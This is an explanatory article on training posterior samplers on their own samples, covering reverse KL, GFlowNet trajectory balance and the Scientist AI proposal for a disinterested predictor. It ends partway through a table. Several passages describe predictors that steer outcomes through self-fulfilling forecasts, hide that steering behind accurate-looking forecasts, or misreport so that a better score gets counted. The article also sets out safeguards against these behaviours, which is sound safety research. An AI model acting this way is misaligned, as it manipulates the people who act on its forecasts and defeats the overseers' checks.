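# Training posterior samplers on their own samples: what stays fixed and what does not

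## Why would a posterior sampler be trained on points it proposes itself?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs using evidence. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a probability assigned before the evidence is seen, and reweights them by how probable each one made that evidence. The result is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, called the posterior. Astronomers use posteriors to characterise merging neutron stars, and ecologists use them to study bird counts. In most problems of any size, nobody can write out the full posterior, so people work with samples from it, which are hypotheses drawn at random in proportion to their posterior probability.

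An amortized sampler is a neural network trained once so that it can then draw approximate posterior samples with little computation. Often there are no correct samples to learn from, so the network is trained on hypotheses that it, or another model trained alongside it, has proposed.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system meant to predict without pursuing goals. It combines a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior with a learned proposal model that suggests explanations for the predictor to evaluate. The paper's safety argument requires that training never favour a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers, so it matters how much a network's own outputs can influence its training.

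### Bayes' rule and its expensive denominator

Write x for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

p(x | D) = p(D | x) · p(x) / p(D).

The prior, p(x), is the probability of hypothesis x before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(D | x), is the probability of the data D if x is true. Their product is the unnormalized posterior, R(x). The normalizing constant, Z, is the sum of R over every hypothesis. With the data held fixed, the posterior is p(x | D) = R(x) / Z.

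Computing R at one hypothesis takes one evaluation of the prior and one of the likelihood. Each can be slow, and *Flow Sampling* (2026), a paper on learned samplers, notes that evaluations in the physical sciences often are. Computing Z requires the same work at every hypothesis. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, gives an example from causal discovery, where each hypothesis is a diagram of arrows between variables, with no loops. Ten variables allow about 10^18 such diagrams, and twenty allow about 10^72. At a billion evaluations a second, computing Z would take about thirty years for ten variables and would be infeasible for twenty. Z has a closed formula for a few matched pairs of prior and likelihood, but Deleu describes these as rare.

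*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an everyday example. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it has rained, but working out how probable rain is given wet grass requires considering the other possible causes, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler, in all their combinations.

Dividing R(x) by R(x′) cancels the constant Z, so we can tell that one hypothesis is 49 times as probable as another without knowing the probability of either.

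### A posterior with four hypotheses

For example, two hypotheses that can each be true (1) or false (0) have four possible combinations. All four are equally probable before the data are seen. The data are strong evidence that the hypotheses are either both true or both false, but don't favor one of these over the other.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood | R (product × 1,000) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
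| 00 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 49 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 49 | 0.49 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.01 |

The factor of 1,000 only makes the numbers round. Multiplying every R by the same factor also multiplies Z by that factor, so it does not change the posterior. Here Z = 49 + 49 + 1 + 1 = 100.

This posterior has two modes, which are regions of high probability separated by regions of low probability. Getting from 00 to 11 by changing one answer at a time requires passing through 01 or 10. The table has only four rows, so the posterior can be computed exactly. One can therefore hide the table from a sampler, reveal R for one row at a time, and check what the sampler has learned against the exact posterior.

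### What amortization buys

The classical way to sample from a distribution without knowing Z is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly changes a hypothesis in small random steps. In its best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, each step proposes a change to the current hypothesis and computes the ratio of the new R to the old one. If the proposals are symmetric, the chain always accepts a move to a higher R, and accepts a move to a lower R with probability equal to the ratio. After enough steps, the hypotheses it visits follow the posterior.

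The number of steps needed can be very large. Suppose a chain starts at 00 and proposes flipping one randomly chosen answer at each step. Both possible moves lead to a hypothesis with R = 1, so the chain accepts them with probability 1/49 and takes 49 steps on average to leave 00. From 01 or 10, the next flip is equally likely to lead back to 00 or on to 11. Moving from one mode to the other therefore takes exactly 100 steps on average. If each mode were a million times as probable as the states between them, it would take about two million. Deleu lists this slow mixing and the similarity of successive samples as known weaknesses of the method.

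The chain also produces nothing that can be reused on the next problem. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) calls such algorithms memoryless, because answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes the alternative, which is to do computation upfront so that many later queries are fast. Those queries may involve new datasets or further samples from one fixed posterior. *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Carter, Elvira and Whitammer, 2026) trains a single sampler over a family of related distributions so that it can adapt to a new member.

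How much time a trained sampler saves depends on the problem. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure*, Habermann, Radev and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of how closely expert annotators agree when they outline skin lesions in 2,394 images. Training took about an hour and a half on a desktop graphics processor. Drawing 4,000 posterior samples then took about 2 seconds, against about 13 minutes for a comparable number from Stan, a standard program for Markov chain sampling. At that rate, the time saved makes up for the training time after about seven refits. On a much smaller model, a classic analysis of coaching effects in eight schools, the trained network and Stan were about equally fast, so the minute of training saved no time.

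Classical methods are improving too. In 2025, the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics reported in *Neural network deciphers gravitational waves from merging neutron stars in a second* that a trained network could characterise a neutron-star merger in about a second, while the fastest traditional methods took about an hour. *Ab Initio Real-Time Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation* (2026) then cut a classical sampler's run time to a median of twelve minutes on one graphics processor, and to about 90 seconds with mild data compression. Amortization is still the better choice for many or urgent queries, but its advantage has shrunk.

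### Learning from samples and learning from scores

Habermann and colleagues had a convenient way to generate training data. They drew parameters from the prior and ran the statistical model forward to simulate a dataset from them. In each pair, the parameters are a correct posterior sample for the dataset. The network, q, learns to give high probability to the parameters that produced each dataset, much as an image generator learns from photographs.

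Training of this kind reduces the forward KL. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the mismatch between two distributions as an average log ratio, and it is zero only when they are equal. It also depends on which distribution supplies the average:

forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x)]

The forward KL averages over points from the posterior p, and the reverse KL averages over points from the sampler q. Suppose that in the four-hypothesis example q gives 0.97 to 00 and 0.01 to each of the others. This matches p exactly on 01 and 10, but p gives 11 a probability of 0.49. The forward KL is about 1.57 (in natural logarithms) and the reverse KL about 0.62, because the error on 11 has a weight of 0.49 in the forward average and 0.01 in the reverse one.

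Estimating the forward KL requires samples from the posterior, which are unavailable in many problems. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026) contrasts sampling, where the distribution is known up to Z but there is little or no data, with ordinary generative modelling, where data are plentiful but the distribution is unknown. For example, a physicist studying a molecule may have an energy function that scores any arrangement of its atoms, but no collection of arrangements in the right proportions, which is what the sampler has to produce.

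The sampler then has to learn from a function that scores any point it is given. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each reading gives the height of one spot but doesn't indicate where to go next, and the person can't be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot.

We therefore need a way to choose the points. Going through all of them would amount to calculating Z again. Choosing uniformly at random works with four hypotheses, but with 10^72 diagrams, nearly every one chosen could have negligible posterior probability. A Markov chain can supply points, but it explores the diagrams slowly, which amortization was supposed to avoid.

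The sampler itself is the cheapest source. For the common kinds of network that Gabrié reviews, its draws are quick and independent of one another, and the network gives the exact probability q(x) of each. As training improves the sampler, more of its draws fall where R is high. The reverse KL also suits the situation, because substituting R(x)/Z for p(x) gives

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) · [log q(x) − log R(x)] + log Z.

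The average is over the sampler's own points, and we can compute everything in the bracket at a single point. Log Z is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't affect which q is best. Minimising this quantity is the usual form of variational inference, which treats finding a posterior as an optimisation problem.

### One training step

Researchers describe the choice of points in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carter, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Samplers and Bridges*, call training on-policy when the points come from the current sampler, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as a store of the sampler's earlier draws or a Markov chain started from those draws. Nguyen, Dau and Thiéry (2026), in *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training*, combine several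 of these sources. Their sampler proposes points, which they correct with reweighting and Markov chains and then store for reuse. GFlowNets, a family of samplers that build a hypothesis piece by piece, can be trained either way, and the older wake-sleep algorithm trains its sampler on cases that a second model generates. In each case, the visitation distribution gives how often each point is used for training.

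In the four-hypothesis example, suppose q starts at 0.25 for every combination before a single on-policy step. For simplicity, suppose also that the training procedure already has the correct estimate of Z, 100. Carter, Choi and colleagues discuss methods that learn Z along with the network. The loss is the squared difference between log q(x) and log (R(x)/Z).

1. The sampler draws a point, say 00.
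2. The program computes R(00) = 49.
3. The target value, the number that the network's output is compared with, is log (49/100), or about −0.71. The network's output is log 0.25, about −1.39.
4. The update adjusts the network to narrow the gap, which raises q(00).

The step does not use R(11), R(01) or R(10). Raising q(00) still lowers the total probability of the other three, because probabilities must sum to one, even though none of them has been scored. Had the draw been 01, the target value would have been log 0.01, and the update would have lowered q(01). Over many steps, the network learns the table one row at a time from the rows it samples.

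Suppose the sampler happens to reach the lopsided distribution above, with 0.97 on 00 and 0.01 on each of the others. On-policy sampling then draws 11 once in a hundred draws on average, and about nine in ten batches of ten draws will not contain it. Uniform sampling would draw it one time in four. The error at 11 is the largest in the table, but 11 is one of the points that on-policy training visits least.

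In principle the difference should not matter. Carter, Choi and colleagues point out that their loss, also a squared one, has the same unique minimum under any visitation distribution that gives every point nonzero probability, provided the network can represent the posterior. But a real training run stops after finitely many draws, and the usual checks may not reveal what it missed. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026), which proposes a test for samplers that have lost part of their target, notes that the quantities practitioners monitor are averages over the model's own samples. A region the sampler rarely draws from therefore rarely enters either the training or the checks. For example, R(11) is fixed at 49, but on-policy training does not compute it until the sampler draws 11.

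## What does it mean for a training target to be independent of the learner's outputs?

In the four-hypothesis example, the target value at 11 is fixed, but the sampler's draws determine whether training ever uses it. A target can therefore be independent of the learner in one respect while the learning depends on it in another. Three questions separate the possibilities, and we can ask them of any training algorithm:

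1. Would the target value at a given point change if the sampler were different?
2. Does the update credit or penalise the sampler for which points it visits?
3. Do the points visited affect which solution training reaches?

### The three questions in the four-hypothesis example

In the training step described earlier, the target at 00 was log (49/100). The target would have been the same for a sampler with quite different probabilities, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer would be yes if the program replaced R(00) with an estimate from the network itself, because a different network would then produce a different target.

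The second question is how the update treats the draw. In that step, the program took the draw of 00 as given and only narrowed the gap there. It could instead lower the average squared error over the sampler's own draws, taking into account that changing q also changes the draws. The lopsided sampler from before, which gives 0.97 to 00 and 0.01 to each of the others, has an average squared error of about 0.60 over its own draws. Suppose we lower q(11) from 0.01 to 0.001 and give the difference to 00. This moves the sampler further from the posterior, in which 11 has a probability of 0.49. Yet the average error falls to about 0.51, because the sampler draws 11, where its error is largest, a tenth as often. An update that rewards this reduction will teach the sampler to avoid 11, although no target value has changed.

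For the third question, suppose that training compares hypotheses in pairs, so that Z cancels. A run that visits only 00, 01 and 10 can teach the network that 00 is 49 times as probable as 01 or 10, but nothing about 11. The network could give 11 a probability of 0.01 or 0.9 and fit the comparisons perfectly either way, as long as the other three shared the remainder in the right proportions. The outcome therefore depends on which hypotheses the run visits, even though the targets are fixed and training doesn't reward the sampler for its visits. Carter, Choi and colleagues' result about unique minima doesn't apply, because the run never visits 11.

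### Consequences inside training and in the world

During training, each draw changes the network, which changes the next draws, and the program may store the point and reuse it. These effects stay inside the computer, but a trained system's answer has effects outside it when somebody acts on the answer.

Both Bengio papers introduced earlier develop the Scientist AI proposal, which is mainly concerned with consequences in the world. In the 2025 paper, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call for a fixed training objective that is independent of real-world interactions. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent can change its surroundings to increase its reward. Their system would change only its own parameters, using a static dataset and a prior chosen in advance.

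An agent trained in a simulator doesn't touch the real world either, and the paper considers whether the same dangers could arise there. It argues that the proposed system differs because it has no explicit reward signal, maintains many hypotheses, keeps no memory between queries, and answers all kinds of questions, not only those about how to reach a goal. The point about reward is less clear-cut than the others. In describing how a sampler explores, the paper calls regions of high posterior probability "high-reward" regions, and a sampler trained on R does receive a score for each point it proposes. Whether this resembles reinforcement learning depends on how the update uses the score, which is the subject of the second question.

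### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A learner's outputs can also change the target through their effects on the world. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, the organisation developing the proposal, gives the example of a Brazilian footballer trying to predict Brazil's World Cup results. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then playing to lose.

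In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied in general how forecasts can influence what they forecast. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to a loan applicant it judges likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a repeating cycle in which someone optimises a model and deploying it shifts the data.

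Perdomo and colleagues work through the mathematics with a biased coin. In a simple version of their example, suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (f − 0.5), where f is the published forecast. A forecast of 50% gives a 70% chance of heads, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. Training scores the forecast by its squared error, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

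| Published forecast | Chance of heads after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Suppose the forecaster starts at 70%, sees heads 74% of the time, and retrains on those results. The new forecast of 74% raises the frequency of heads to 74.8%, and with further rounds the forecast approaches 75%. A forecast of 75% produces heads 75% of the time, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

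The forecast with the lowest error, called the performatively optimal forecast, is 83.3%. It overstates the chance of heads by almost seven points but still scores better than the accurate forecast, because publishing it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

The answer to the first question is yes throughout this example, since the frequency of heads depends on the forecast. The answer to the second depends on the training method. Retraining treats the latest results as fixed, so it doesn't reward the forecaster for changing the coin, and it leads to an accurate forecast. Searching directly for the forecast with the lowest error after publication does reward that change, and it leads to an exaggerated forecast.

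This conflict between accuracy and score is common. Statisticians use proper scoring rules to encourage honest forecasts. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster with no influence over the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule, there are situations where forecasts influence outcomes and the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild conditions on how forecasts affect outcomes, self-consistent and best-scoring forecasts almost never coincide.

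The result of retraining can depend on the starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, which readers consider when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula they use for the readers' response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. If the formula is applied repeatedly, retraining from 50% moves towards 10%, while retraining from 70% moves towards 90%, so the starting forecast affects whether the bank is likely to survive. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also gives a case where methods that search for a stable forecast arrive at the one with the largest expected error after deployment.

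A Bayesian posterior over a fixed dataset doesn't have this feedback. If a sampler gives 00 a probability of 0.97, the prior and likelihood of 00 don't change. Feedback can return only if the system's outputs affect the data used in a later round of training.

### Fixed targets can still leave an incentive

Making a forecast conditional on how people respond to it can stop it from changing its own target. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example about Covid-19. Suppose that policymakers introduce social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and that distancing always prevents them. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so no forecast can be right. But two separate forecasts, one with distancing and one without,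 can both be right. If the forecast affects cases only through the policy, the correct answer for each policy doesn't depend on the forecast. The paper calls such a target forecast-invariant.

Boeken and colleagues then prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even when the target has this property. Suppose the true chance of many cases is 50% with distancing and 90% without it, and policymakers choose whichever option has the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports these figures honestly, the policymakers choose distancing, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 95% for distancing, the policymakers choose not to distance, so only the honest 90% forecast is scored and the expected error is 0.09. Both targets stay the same, but the forecaster lowers the expected error by changing which one is used for scoring. The lopsided sampler likewise lowered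 its average error by avoiding 11.

### Requirements for a disinterested predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turn the informal idea of isolation from the world into a set of requirements. Their Predictor, Q, answers a query with Q(b | a), an estimate of the probability that statement b is true given statement a. The training target is the posterior Pₙ, the prior P₀ conditioned on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records.

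The Predictor must also be able to answer questions about the effects of its own answers. The paper therefore treats a published answer as an intervention, meaning something set from outside to a chosen value. For the coin, the question becomes how probable heads would be if the system published f. The correct answer is 0.7 + 0.2 × (f − 0.5), whatever the system actually publishes. Separate code then selects an answer that remains correct once published, which here is 75%. If several qualify, as with the bank run, the code must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier non-technical overview, proposes similar hypothetical questions but says that ensuring accurate answers remains an open problem.

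Training has to meet two requirements. The first is that the objective J, the quantity that training tries to minimise, must be zero when Q equals the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, so that the posterior is the only perfect solution. This matters because, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explained in 2025, if several answers were equally correct, a hidden process could choose among them for their effects. A query can have more than one correct answer when it assumes something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition has probability zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero and any answer fits. The system must therefore reject such queries.

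A unique minimum specifies where perfect training would end, but not how training gets there or which imperfect predictor it produces if it stops early. The other requirement covers the whole process. The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing between saved versions of the network must not reward or penalise a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers.

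The clause about saved versions rules out an incentive that is easy to miss. Suppose that retraining has produced one coin forecaster that outputs 75%, and a random error has produced another that outputs 83.3%. If developers publish forecasts from each and keep the one with the lower error, they will keep the one that exaggerates. This selection rewards it for influencing the coin, even though no single update did. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the general problem. A content recommender can improve its results by making better predictions or by changing who its users are, and a change to the training regime can expose an incentive to change the users that previously had no effect.

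Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allow developers to record the effects of deployment and add them to the dataset for a later training run. The target is therefore fixed within a run but can change between runs. Such changes bring back some of the feedback in performative prediction, although training on hypothetical questions should help the Predictor separate the effect of a published answer from everything else.

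### Reshuffling the future

The paper also defines indifference to consequences mathematically. If we swap some possible futures for others that were equally probable beforehand, a system with no preference between them should treat them alike.

More precisely, the definition considers every reversible rearrangement σ of the possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. The past includes the dataset and anything that could have caused it, while the Predictor's published answers belong to the future. Rearranging the worlds also rearranges statements about them. The rearranged predictor, σQ, answers each query as Q would answer its rearranged counterpart:

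(σQ)(b | a) = Q(σb | σa).

Suppose a fair lottery tomorrow will draw either a red or a blue ball. One permitted σ exchanges red and blue. If Q assigns probability 0.6 to red and 0.4 to blue, σQ assigns 0.4 to red and 0.6 to blue. The paper defines consequence-invariance separately for the predictor, the objective and the training process ν.

| Invariant object | Condition for every σ | In the lottery |
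|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Q = σQ | Red and blue get the same probability |
| Objective | J(Q) = J(σQ) | Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 get the same loss as 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Training process | ν(σQₜ given σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ given Qₜ₋₁) | An update from 0.6 to 0.55 for red is as likely as the mirror-image update for blue |

A randomly initialized network will almost certainly fail the condition for predictors, and a network with small errors can fail it too. The paper therefore requires invariance only of the objective and the training process. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, published four months earlier, also required it of the trained estimator.

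### Why the posterior is invariant

The posterior itself does satisfy the condition for predictors. The proof has four steps, and applies whenever the conditional probabilities exist:

1. By definition, Pₙ(σb | σa) = P₀(σb | σa, Dₙ).
2. The dataset lies in the past, which σ leaves unchanged. We can therefore replace Dₙ with σDₙ.
3. Writing the conditional probability as a ratio gives P₀(σb and σa and σDₙ) / P₀(σa and σDₙ).
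4. Since σ preserves prior probabilities, removing it from the numerator and the denominator changes neither. The ratio becomes P₀(b and a and Dₙ) / P₀(a and Dₙ), which is Pₙ(b | a).

The second step requires that the data not depend on the answers the Predictor will later publish, so the paper excludes any causal model in which a published answer affects the dataset used to train that Predictor. The fourth step makes the result depend on the prior. If the prior favours red over blue, swapping the two colours changes the prior, so the definition does not restrict how a predictor treats them.

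Invariance doesn't make a predictor accurate. One that answers 0.5 to every query is invariant too.

### Steering a random walk

The paper's main example is a position on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability of moving right. The real probability then equals the published one, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast within those limits is correct.

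This gives a predictor considerable freedom to steer the position. It could publish 3/4 whenever the position is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The position would then tend to return to 5, and every forecast would be accurate, so checking forecasts against results would not reveal the steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly finds, in a more general setting, that predictors can actively shape their data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

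Consequence-invariance does exclude this strategy. Consider the rearrangement that reflects the number line around zero. It exchanges left and right, reverses the random bits behind each step, and replaces each published probability of moving right with one minus that probability. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z).

The predictor must publish exactly 1/2 at position 0, and if it publishes 3/4 at position 2, it must publish 1/4 at position −2. But steering towards 5 would require it to publish 3/4 at all three positions.

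Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that a predictor can still steer towards zero, because reflection leaves zero where it is. For example, a predictor that pushes right from every negative position and left from every positive one satisfies the equation. They add that, more generally, the protection depends on how many symmetries map an outcome to a distinct alternative that the query language can express. The paper doesn't analyse how many such symmetries realistic cases would have.

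The result also depends on the prior over the published answers. In the example, the prior is uniform over all possible answers, so reflecting them preserves it. If the prior instead put all its probability on one particular set of self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the set that steers towards 5, those forecasts would be the posterior and would therefore be invariant. The authors conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

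A variant of the example needs neither the special position nor the assumption about published answers. The positions form a ring, and a random offset after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. Changing the random bits behind the offset can turn any position into any other without altering the published answers. An invariant predictor must therefore treat all the positions alike, so it cannot steer towards any one of them. This protection is much stronger, but only because the ring is perfectly symmetrical, and few real decisions involve outcomes that are so evenly matched.

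### From the definition to a training procedure

It remains unclear how closely the formal definition matches the ban on rewarding consequences, and the paper leaves this question for future work. It does argue informally that an invariant objective excludes the most obvious violations. Suppose that two predictors are equally accurate, but the objective favours one because deploying it makes a red ball more likely. If we exchange red and blue, the objective should favour the other. An invariant objective must give each predictor the same loss before and after the exchange, so it cannot favour a predictor for making red more likely.

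They also suggest building a suitable objective by separating beliefs that explain the past from predictions about the future. Training on past data would shape the explanatory beliefs. Training on future predictions would then use those beliefs, but a stop-gradient would treat them as constants, so errors about the future could not alter them. Without the stop-gradient, training might favour an explanation of the past because of the forecasts it leads to. They say this approach meets the informal requirement, but have not established whether it meets the formal one.

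According to the paper, training will be invariant if the objective averages a separate loss for each query, using weights that the rearrangements leave unchanged. A learner's choice of training points can matter because it affects these weights. In the lottery, the correct probability is 0.5 for each colour. Suppose that training visits the question about red twice as often as the one about blue, and that the Predictor answers 0.6 for red and 0.5 for blue. With squared errors, the average loss is about 0.0067. Exchanging the two answers halves it to about 0.0033, so the objective is not invariant, even though both targets are fixed and nothing in training measures a consequence. If training instead visits whichever question has the larger error twice as often, exchanging the answers also exchanges the weights, and the loss stays at 0.0067. A learner can therefore influence its own training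 points without breaking the symmetry of the objective if the rule for choosing them treats red and blue alike.

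## In GFlowNet training, what depends on the sampler and what does not?

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is an amortized sampler that builds each hypothesis through a sequence of small choices. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and used it to propose drug molecules, each assembled from up to eight chemical fragments. Training aims to make the probability of sampling each finished object x proportional to its score R(x). If R(x) is the prior times the likelihood, the result is a posterior sampler.

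The first of the three questions is whether the target value at a given point would change if the sampler were different. For a GFlowNet, the answer differs between parts of the target, because training compares the network's outputs both with R and with other numbers the network produces.

### Building a hypothesis in steps

In the four-hypothesis example, a GFlowNet can start with both answers undecided, written ??, and fill them in one at a time in either order. It can reach 00 through 0?, where only the first answer is settled, or through ?0, where only the second is. So two paths lead to each hypothesis.

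The forward policy, P_F, gives the probability of each next step. There are four possible steps from ?? and two from 0? or any other half-finished state. Multiplying the forward probabilities along a path gives the probability of the path, P_F(path). The sampler's probability for a hypothesis x, q(x), is the sum of P_F(path) over all the paths that end at x.

If training made the probability of every path proportional to the R of the hypothesis at its end, hypotheses with more paths would be sampled too often. Bengio, Jain and colleagues prove that a hypothesis x with n(x) paths would appear in proportion to n(x) · R(x). This does no harm when every hypothesis has two paths. But the arrows of a ten-arrow causal diagram can be added in 3,628,800 orders, and those of a three-arrow diagram in only six, so the sampler would heavily favour diagrams with more arrows.

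The backward policy, P_B, corrects for this. It starts from a finished hypothesis x and gives the probability of each possible previous state. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives P_B(path given x), which sums to one over all the paths to x, so P_B divides R(x) among those paths. If it divides R(x) evenly, each of the two paths to 00 gets 24.5 of the 49.

The word "flow" comes from an analogy with water. Z units enter at the starting state and split at every step, and R(x) units leave at each hypothesis x. The flow F(s) is the amount that passes through state s. With an even backward policy, 24.5 units pass through 0? on the way to 00 and 0.5 on the way to 01, so F(0?) is 25. The correct forward policy splits the water in the same proportions, so from 0? it moves to 00 with probability 24.5/25, or 0.98, and to 01 with probability 0.02.

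### Trajectory balance

We can calculate the flow along one path from either end. Starting from the beginning, it is Z · P_F(path). Starting from the finished hypothesis, it is R(x) · P_B(path given x). Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this equality into a training loss. Since Z is unknown, they replaced it with an estimate, Ẑ, which training adjusts along with the network:

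loss = (log Ẑ + log P_F(path) − log R(x) − log P_B(path given x))²

Suppose that Ẑ starts at 8, the forward policy gives equal probability to every available step, and the backward policy always splits evenly. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The sampler draws the path from ?? through 0? to 00. Its forward probability is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.
2. The program computes R(00) = 49.
3. The estimated flow is 8 × 1/8 = 1 from the beginning of the path and 49 × 1/2 = 24.5 from the end.
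4. The difference between the logarithms is about −3.20, so the loss is about 10.2.
5. The update raises both Ẑ and the probability of the path. If every choice has its own adjustable score and the step size is 0.1, Ẑ rises to about 15.2 and the path's probability rises from 0.125 to about 0.25.

If the path had ended at 01, the flow calculated from the end would have been 0.5, and the update would have lowered both numbers. When training is complete, Ẑ is 100 and the path to 00 has probability 0.245, so both calculations give 24.5.

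### Why zero loss gives correct samples

Whitammer and colleagues prove that a sampler with zero loss draws hypotheses in proportion to R. They assume that R is positive everywhere and that the training distribution has full support, meaning it gives every complete path a nonzero probability.

1. The loss is a square, so it is never negative. Its average can be zero only if it is zero on every path that the training distribution can draw. Full support means that these are all the paths there are.
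2. Every path therefore satisfies Ẑ · P_F(path) = R(x) · P_B(path given x).
3. For any one hypothesis x, add up these equations over all the paths that lead to it. The left side becomes Ẑ · q(x). The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities sum to one. So q(x) = R(x) / Ẑ.
4. Now add up over all hypotheses. The probabilities q(x) sum to one, so Ẑ must equal the sum of R, which is Z. Therefore q(x) = R(x) / Z.

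The proof introduces full support in the first step, but the third and fourth steps depend on it because they sum over all paths and all hypotheses. For example, if a run never visits 11, the probabilities of the other three hypotheses sum to 51/Ẑ at zero loss. Nothing then determines Ẑ, so 11 can again have almost any probability.

Like Carter, Choi and colleagues' result about unique minima, the theorem places no other condition on where the training points come from, as long as the network can represent the solution. A GFlowNet can therefore learn entirely from paths that another process generated, as Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) point out in *GFlowNet Foundations*. In practice, full support is hard to achieve. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* that many problems have too many hypotheses for training to visit them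 all.

### The score

For a posterior, log R(x) comes from the prior, the likelihood and the data, so it doesn't depend on the sampler. If the program can only estimate R with some random error, that error can distort the target, but it doesn't depend on the sampler either. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues explain that training on a noisy score amounts to using the average of log R. Suppose the program estimates R(00) at half its true value half the time and at one and a half times its true value otherwise. The estimates are right on average, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to only 87% of the true value.

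The score does depend on the sampler if it is rebuilt from the sampler's output. In one of their drug experiments, Bengio, Jain and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 molecules to predict the results of a docking program, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. They then trained a GFlowNet with the model's predictions as the score R. After each round, they ran the docking program on 200 molecules from the GFlowNet and used the results to update the model. From the second round on, R depended on which molecules earlier versions of the sampler had proposed.

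### The estimate of Z

If we treat log P_F(path) as the network's output, its target under trajectory balance is log R(x) + log P_B(path given x) − log Ẑ. The last term is learned, so the target changes during training. In the worked example, the initial target for the path's probability is 24.5/8, or about 3.1, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. After the update, the target is about 1.6. The path's probability is then 0.25, slightly above its correct value, but another visit would push it higher because Ẑ is too low.

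Ẑ also depends on which paths the sampler draws. Whitammer and colleagues note that updating it amounts to keeping a weighted moving average of log [R(x) · P_B(path given x)] minus log P_F(path). If the lopsided sampler, with its 0.97 on 00, uses the two paths to each hypothesis equally often, averaging over its own draws gives a Ẑ of about 54, little more than half the true Z. The target for q(00) is then 49/54, or about 0.91, although the correct probability is 0.49.

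In on-policy training, where paths come from the sampler itself, an error in Ẑ doesn't change the average update to the forward policy. The error multiplies the targets of all paths by the same factor, and the network can't raise the probabilities of all paths at once. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov et al., 2023) describes log Ẑ as a baseline, the reinforcement-learning term for a number that can make updates less noisy without changing their average. With a fixed backward policy, the average on-policy update is also proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL between path distributions. When the paths come from another source, the error generally doesn't cancel, and a poor Ẑ can push the policy in the wrong direction until Ẑ improves.

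Another option is to compare hypotheses in pairs, so that Z cancels. Whitammer and colleagues show how to do this for a GFlowNet by dividing one path's equation by another's.

### The backward policy

Developers can fix P_B, for example by splitting the flow evenly among all previous states, or let the network learn it. Changing P_B changes the flow through each path but not the total that reaches each hypothesis. The table below compares the even split with one that gives 80% of the flow to paths that settle the first answer before any other.

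| Correct flow | Even split | 80:20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Path to 00 through 0? | 24.5 | 39.2 |
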